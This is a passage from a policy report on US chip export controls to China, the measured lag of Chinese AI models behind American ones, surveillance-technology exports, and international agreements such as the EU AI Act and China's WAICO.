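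Investigators suspected a much larger customer, the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed, of diverting chips to China. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and the US government began investigating it in 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, the Commerce Department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the investigators. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, a month after a scandal broke over ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive.

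Nvidia has stopped selling to Megaspeed. Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he ordered the block in October 2025, but that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers that build its chips into servers and sell them in Southeast Asia about it. He also said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Huang told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By December 2026 he had acknowledged seeing reports of it, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said*.

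Legal sales create a separate problem because buyers can pass the chips on to others inside China. Reuters reported that a Chinese university on the US blacklist, with deep ties to the army, bought H200s in October 2026. Tracking a chip's location would help show whether it had left Malaysia for China, but not whether an approved company in Beijing was using it to run a job for the police.

### Chinese chip production

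Controls on chip-making tools have delayed China's mass production of AI chips by years, according to RAND's 2025 assessment. RAND found that Huawei's Ascend chips were slower than Nvidia's and available in smaller numbers, and that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware.

More recent production figures are unreliable. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, says Huawei produced 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026 but gives no source. He is a former Republican congressman arguing against new chip restrictions, so a high figure helps his case. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If both numbers were right, Huawei's rate of production would have risen almost sixfold in about a year. That is possible, but the figures may also count different things, since some Ascend products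 combine two pieces of silicon in one package. Even an accurate count would need adjusting for each chip's speed and memory.

Chinese buyers' behaviour is better evidence that domestic chips cannot yet fully replace American ones. By the end of October 2026, the asking price for an eight-chip H200 server on the unofficial Chinese market had tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). The American and Chinese governments both contributed to the shortage behind this rise, so the increase cannot be attributed to American controls alone.

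### How far behind Chinese models are

If chip controls slow the development of frontier AI, Chinese models should lag behind American ones. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about 8 months behind the American frontier.

CAISI uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ, from which models solved which tasks:

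probability that a model solves a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI reports ability on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 about 1,000 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260. On a task that V4 had a 50 percent chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have a 75 percent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI also estimates the gap in time by comparing how the best American and Chinese models have improved. V4's results were similar to those of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

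The measured gap between DeepSeek's V4 and American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 was roughly level with American models that were 2 months old. It also scored between 96 and 97 percent on CAISI's mathematics tests, close to the leaders. But it solved 46 percent of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5, and scored 44 percent on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5. Private tests deserve weight because developers can't easily train for them. CAISI has a conflict of interest, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

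Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds a lag of about 4 months between the best open-weight models from any country and the best models overall. CAISI instead compares China with the United States, so a strong open-weight model from an American or French company would shorten Epoch's lag without affecting CAISI's. The two also use different benchmarks. When Epoch compared Chinese and American models on its own index in January 2026, it found an average lag since 2023 of 7 months, close to CAISI's figure.

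| Estimate | What it compares | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures, as CAISI interprets them | DeepSeek V4 and American models | Chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| CAISI | Best Chinese and best American models | 16 benchmarks, some of them private | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, open models | Best open-weight models and best models overall | Index of many benchmarks | About 4 months |
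| Epoch AI, by country | Chinese and American models since 2023 | The same index | 7 months on average |

These lags may already be out of date. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reportedly beat the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on some benchmarks, according to HRIC. The lags also don't measure what the controls achieved. American companies had more money and an earlier start, so Chinese models might have lagged without any controls, and they might lag by more if Chinese companies had been unable to smuggle or rent chips. Finally, the lags measure only the quality of the models. A country short of chips could train one excellent model and still be unable to offer it to as many users, or run as many copies, as a country with more chips.

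### Camera and face-recognition companies

In October 2019 the United States put 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were government bodies, mostly police. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The United States later added more surveillance companies. One was the camera maker Tiandy, added in December 2022 partly because it had helped Iran's Revolutionary Guards obtain American goods.

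Hikvision's revenue rose 60 percent, from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024. Its profit was about 12 billion yuan in both years, so its margins shrank. The listing may have contributed by raising its costs, but China's property slump and weaker local government budgets could also explain the change. SenseTime's revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.8 billion in 2022, as sales of its city systems roughly halved. Because that fall came three years after the listing, it is more consistent with zero-Covid disruption and tight city budgets than with a shortage of American parts.

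The Entity List restricts only these companies' purchases, so it was never likely to stop their sales. A company can also get around the restrictions by stockpiling American components, replacing them with Chinese ones or redesigning its product, which is easier for cameras than for data centres. The listing probably did more harm to the companies' reputations and their access to foreign investors. Separate American rules have restricted sales of their equipment in the United States, which protects American buyers from the cameras but does little for people in Xinjiang.

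BIS also has to track the subsidiaries of listed companies. In March 2023 it added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang, more than three years after listing the parent. In September 2025 it automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but in November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. AsiaOne reports that by July 2026 BIS was holding back some additions to the list. If the US government uses a human rights measure as a concession in trade talks, listed companies have a reason to wait for the next deal.

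### Europe's rules on surveillance exports

The European Union's dual-use regulation covers goods with both civilian and military or security uses. Since September 2021 it has had special rules for "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring or extracting data from information and telecommunications systems. Exporters need a licence for any product on the EU's control list. They also need one for an unlisted product if their government tells them it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must report it to the government.

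The EU's test addresses human rights more directly than the one for American chips, but it excludes much of the equipment that police use to watch people. In guidance from October 2024, the European Commission advised that ordinary cameras filming public places are not covered, because they don't collect data from telecommunications systems. Face-recognition software that analyses stored video could be covered, but only if its makers specially designed it for covert surveillance. Surveillance through a visible camera on a metro platform is hard to call covert, even if police secretly use the software to look for protesters.

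Phone-hacking software fits the definition much better, so the regulation is better suited to the spyware trade than to the smart-city packages that African governments buy. Even a broader definition would have little effect on those packages, because Chinese companies supply most of them and don't need a European licence.

### American technology in Chinese policing

In September 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published an investigation into how American companies had helped build China's surveillance system. It found that American firms had supplied Chinese police with software, servers, storage, DNA testing equipment and other technology for more than two decades. The reporters used leaked emails and databases from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, along with government and company documents and procurement records.

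The best-documented link to political repression involves IBM. According to AP, IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor in 2009 on designs for a national police intelligence system. Landasoft, a former IBM business partner, later developed its own software based on IBM's i2 program, which maps connections between people. Police in Xinjiang used Landasoft's software in the IJOP, the platform that selected Uyghurs for detention. IBM told AP that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, but Landasoft kept the knowledge it had gained from the partnership.

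AP also reported that Nvidia and Intel had worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras, until US sanctions stopped them. The Entity List therefore ended some direct cooperation, but it applied only to the companies it named. AP found a 2022 post in which Nvidia promoted the use of its chips by other Chinese surveillance firms, including one that made software to identify people by how they walk. Nvidia told AP that those relationships had ended.

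Most of the companies AP contacted said they had followed the law, and many of the sales were probably legal. Congress banned exports of crime-control equipment to China after the Tiananmen killings, but the ban covers only a list of products, such as handcuffs and fingerprinting equipment. General-purpose servers and databases are not on the list, however useful they are to the police. AP's investigation is strong evidence that American technology reached systems used for political control, and that the rules had not kept up with what police departments buy. It can't show whether earlier controls would have prevented those systems or led police to buy slower Chinese equipment sooner.

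### Whether the controls are worth their costs

Supporters argue that chip controls give other countries a lead of several months, and so time to prepare for advanced models that may have dangerous military uses. Scarce chips also force Chinese companies to choose between training new models and serving customers. Alibaba's request for 950,000 chips suggests that supply is a constraint, though companies that expect rationing sometimes ask for more than they need.

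Opponents argue that export controls give Chinese chip makers a protected market and encourage the state to finance them. RAND agrees that the controls will probably strengthen parts of China's chip industry, but still considers them important for slowing the country's AI development. The government set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, so the controls did not create the policy of state funding, though they probably made it more urgent. HRIC notes that DeepSeek is reportedly developing its own chip for running models, to rely less on both Nvidia and Huawei.

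Huang argued that selling the H200 would keep Chinese chipmakers from taking over their home market. Beijing's decision to hold back chips that Washington had approved is evidence against this, because it shows that the Chinese government is willing to accept a shortage now to become independent later. An opponent of controls could answer that Beijing only became so set on independence because earlier bans had shown how easily Washington could cut it off. Even if that is right, lifting the bans now would not restore trust. A successful Chinese chip industry could also supply other autocracies without American conditions, which would be a lasting harm of the controls.

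The controls have worked for frontier training, but with long delays. The H800 remained legal to export to China for a year after the first rule, and Chinese companies could rent banned chips abroad for four years. Both gaps helped them, but they still had to train with fewer and often weaker chips than their American competitors. The H200 licences would have removed much of that disadvantage if Beijing had let the chips in.

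Export controls have not kept up with everyday surveillance, because Chinese companies can make or legally buy the modest hardware it needs. The largest listed camera maker has grown since 2019. A stricter chip threshold might make large-scale video analysis more expensive, but it would not affect the watchlists that Moscow has used to find protesters.

Chip controls are even less useful against models that anyone can download. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models, but it exempted open-weight ones, and the November 2026 rule removed the control on weights. Once a developer has published a model, controls on the chips used to train it cannot stop a police agency from downloading it. The agency needs only enough hardware to run the model, and a model 4 or 8 months behind the frontier can still summarise a dissident's messages.

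## International agreements and whether they cover state surveillance

Export controls restrict sellers, so they do little to restrain a government that already has the cameras or the model. An international agreement could limit how governments use AI on their own people. To do that, it would have to be binding, cover the state's use of AI at home, and not exempt everything a government calls national security. It would also have to include China, Russia and Iran, where political use of surveillance AI is best documented.

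### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (2024) was the first binding international treaty on AI. In the preamble, the parties oppose the use of AI for repression, including arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship.

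Article 3 applies the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them, which would cover face recognition by the police. Parties must offer people effective remedies when AI violates their rights. They must also assess whether some uses need a ban, but a government can conclude that none do.

The same article lets a party exempt activities related to protecting its national security interests from the convention's duties, such as those on remedies and risk assessment. These activities must still comply with international human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Hong Kong's police list national security among the purposes of their camera network. A party to the convention could list the same purpose for its own cameras and exempt part of the network.

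The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. By mid-2025 more than a dozen states and the European Union had signed, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan, but none had ratified. Russia left the Council in 2022, and China and Iran have not signed. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to states with "the same values", so the drafters do not seem to have expected these three to join.

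Nobody can take a complaint to an international court under this convention, even in a country that ratifies it. Governments report to a conference of the parties on what they have done. The convention would probably matter most in countries where judges are already independent and could use it to interpret national law.

### The EU's bans on biometric surveillance

The EU's AI Act is binding law in all 27 member states, and some of its bans apply to the police. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. It also prohibits using people's biometric data to infer their political opinions or religion, and using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime.

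The best-known ban covers live face recognition by police in public places. It has three exceptions:

- searching for specific missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a foreseeable terrorist attack;
- finding someone suspected of a listed serious crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Police need approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the data. Each country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and it can allow fewer of them or none.

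Under these rules, police could scan a demonstration for a murder suspect but not for people with unpaid protest fines. The software would then compare every demonstrator's face with the suspect's. The list of serious crimes includes terrorism, so a government that prosecutes its opponents as terrorists could use this exception against them if the courts allowed it.

The Act's rules depend on a search's timing as well as its purpose. If Glukhin had protested in an EU country, the ban would have covered the use of live cameras to find him in the metro, but not a search of the Telegram photographs days later. The Act has separate rules for later searches, which generally require approval within 48 hours and forbid untargeted use. However, *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed key parts of the Act until December 2027, and these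 rules are among them. The bans remain in effect.

Hungary passed its law on identifying people at banned assemblies about six weeks after the EU AI Act's prohibitions took effect. Attending a march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so using live face recognition to find participants would be illegal, though comparing photographs afterwards might be legal.

The AI Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency's system is therefore exempt, but if the police use it to investigate ordinary crimes, that use falls under the Act.

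### How long the rules took

Police in Europe were using live face recognition for years before any law dealt with it specifically.

| Date | Deployment | Binding rule or ruling |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | London police try it at the Notting Hill Carnival | |
| August 2017 | German federal police start a trial with volunteers at a Berlin station | |
| September 2017 | Moscow has it running on more than 3,000 cameras | |
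| May 2018 | | EU countries must let police process biometric data only where strictly necessary |
| August 2020 | | An English appeal court finds South Wales Police's use unlawful |
| July 2023 | | The European Court of Human Rights rules for Glukhin |
| February 2025 | | The EU's ban on live use takes effect |
| May 2026 | London police use it at a protest for the first time | |
| December 2027 | | The EU's rules on later searches are due to take effect |

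The EU ban came seven and a half years after the Berlin trial. The gap is longer for searches of stored pictures. Dutch police have had a system for these since 2016, and the specific rules will take effect about 11 years after that if the EU does not postpone them again.

Police still faced some legal limits in the meantime. The English court relied on general privacy, data protection and equality law, without any statute on AI, and ruled three years after South Wales Police began using facial recognition. General law can therefore work, but only if somebody finds out about the surveillance and sues. The EU ban doesn't bind police in London because Britain has left the EU.

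### The UN, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the G7

The United Nations includes China, Russia and Iran, but its new AI bodies can't bind them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue on governing it. The panel has 40 members, who summarise research without prescribing policy. Governments can raise human rights at the dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. Both bodies cover only non-military uses of AI, which include domestic policing. The panel could publish evidence on surveillance that a government would find harder to dismiss than a rival's accusation.

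Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. It is not a treaty, and each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale. The lists have included tools for delivering spyware and systems for monitoring internet traffic since 2013, but they do not include ordinary cameras or face-recognition software. The arrangement also does not limit what a government does with equipment it makes or already owns. China is not a member, and Russia, which is, can block additions to the lists because members decide by consensus.

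The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Canada in June 2025 and condemned transnational repression, in which a state threatens or harms its critics in other countries. They promised to share information and train people to detect it online. Harrison and Wisniak note that the G7 recognised the practice as a cybersecurity risk and a threat to national sovereignty. One of their examples is a deepfake video that Chinese state-linked actors reportedly circulated to discredit Rushan Abbas, a Uyghur activist in the United States.

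The statement is not binding, and it doesn't cover repression at home. It would apply if a Chinese state security bureau asked Claude for the route of a march in Vancouver, but not if it watched a march in China. The evidence that AI in particular drives transnational repression is also limited. In the longer *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (2026), Harrison and Wisniak acknowledge that they combine documented cases with hypothetical ones, and that it is often hard to tell whether AI was involved.

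### Binding agreements that can help the police

Some binding international rules require or encourage states to collect more data. Harrison and Wisniak list several that repressive governments could exploit, including UN Security Council Resolution 2396 of 2017. The resolution requires every UN member to develop watchlists of known and suspected terrorists, and systems for collecting biometric data to identify them, which can include face recognition. States must comply with human rights law, but the resolution doesn't define terrorism. A government can therefore call its opponents terrorists, put them on a watchlist, and say the resolution requires it to keep one.

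The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. It will let countries ask each other for electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Russia's law on "false information" about its army, with sentences of up to 15 years, would qualify. The country that receives the request can refuse if the act isn't a crime under its own law, or if it suspects political persecution. This protection depends on officials checking the alleged act and the motive for the request, and it is weakest when both governments want to silence the same people.

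### China's AI cooperation organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, when he presented a 13-point plan for AI governance, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai.

The members include Russia, Belarus and Cuba, but also elected governments such as Brazil's and South Africa's. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Iran, Sudan and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists all eight). By mid-August the total was 38. Five of the 11 African countries in the smart-city survey are members: Algeria, Kenya, Mozambique, Senegal and Zambia. Georgia has signed both this agreement and the Council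 of Europe's convention, so a government can evidently sign both.

The WAICO agreement creates a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. It commits the organisation to the UN Charter, national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity", according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards. The organisation's priorities are training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) adds that AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Neither summary mentions limits on state surveillance or rules on political content.

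It is unclear whether the agreement has taken effect. China's legislature ratified it in November, according to a foreign ministry briefing described in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026). The Russian state broadcaster Vesti reports that Russia's government accepted it the same month. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so it may have confused the two.

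The main argument for the organisation is that it would widen access to AI. Poorer countries have few chips and AI researchers, and little influence over the companies that have them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*). HRIC reports that China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year in total. The Next Web found no independent confirmation of the 5,000 figure.

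Veronika Blablová writes that China may also look like a steadier supplier of AI than the United States, whose rules on foreign access have changed quickly. Her comment appears in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. She adds that the World AI Cooperation Organization could improve safety if it led Chinese developers to test their models more rigorously.

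Critics worry about what else members will adopt. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in the same collection that training officials and setting technical standards gradually change what governments regard as normal. In his view, China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" means in practice deferring to state control of information. A week after the signing, China called on countries to "respect each other's digital sovereignty" in a paper on cyber governance. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) also describes the organisation as part of an attempt to set the rules for AI.

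Technical standards are the most plausible way for political controls to spread. Harmonising them is one of the main functions of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to a communications body of former Soviet states (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)). China's standard for generative AI lists subversion alongside privacy violations as a risk, so a country that copied the whole standard would adopt political censorship as part of a safety test. China also has companies that could do the filtering. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) describes how the Communist Party has encouraged a market in censorship technology, which makes it cheaper for firms to comply.

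So far this is a forecast, and none of these critics identifies a member that has adopted censorship rules because of the organisation. Caster himself calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far. Blablová thinks the organisation mostly repackages training and cooperation that China already offered. African governments bought Chinese surveillance systems for more than a decade before the organisation existed. If members adopt Chinese controls, it will be hard to tell whether the organisation persuaded them or they joined because they already wanted such controls.

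The organisation's emphasis on sovereignty could also be used against China. Harrison and Wisniak cite the legal argument that policing people abroad without the host country's consent violates that country's sovereignty, and that monitoring exiles online can count as such policing. A member that took the principle seriously could object to Chinese surveillance of Uyghurs living on its territory.

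The American response has concerned partners' loyalty rather than surveillance. The Next Web describes a draft State Department letter warning 35 partner countries against "duplicative initiatives" in AI. The draft didn't name China's organisation, and the department had not sent it by mid-August.

### The US–China dialogue

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Days later, after President Xi met President Trump in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According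 to InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, the announcement did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

The announced agenda for the US-China AI talks does not include surveillance or censorship. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Experts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two countries to discuss comprehensive AI governance. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

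In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The Russian outlet's report does not mention a formal session. Censorship could still come up indirectly, because Chinese developers test their models for banned political content as well as for dangerous capabilities. American officials could discuss tests for dangerous capabilities without endorsing tests for political content.

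The talks may be possible only if they leave out repression, since China treats its political controls as an internal matter. A channel that stopped a runaway cyberattack from becoming a military crisis would be valuable even if it didn't help dissidents.

### Human rights law that already applies

The most relevant binding agreement is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966, which protects privacy, expression and peaceful assembly whatever technology a government uses. It allows some restrictions for national security, but they must be necessary and have a basis in law. Russia and Iran are parties. China signed in 1998 but has never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined.

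A Russian protester can complain to the UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, because Russia has accepted the complaints procedure, but Iran has not. The committee can't force a government to comply. A new treaty on surveillance AI would also be hard to enforce unless it gave someone outside the government access to police records and a way to penalize violations.

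| Agreement | Binding? | Covers a government's use of AI on its own people? | National security exempt? | China, Russia or Iran included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | Yes | Yes, if a party chooses | None |
| EU AI Act bans | Yes | Yes, including live face recognition by police | Yes | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | No | They can discuss it | Military uses are excluded | All three |
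| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | No, only exports | Each state decides on its own exports | Russia |
| G7 statement | No | Only critics living abroad | No exemption, but no legal duty either | None |
| WAICO | Yes, as a founding agreement | No limit in its published aims | No limit to exempt it from | All three |
| US–China dialogue | No | Not on the announced agenda | Not applicable | China |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Yes | Yes, whatever the technology | No, but it allows necessary restrictions | Russia and Iran; China has only signed |
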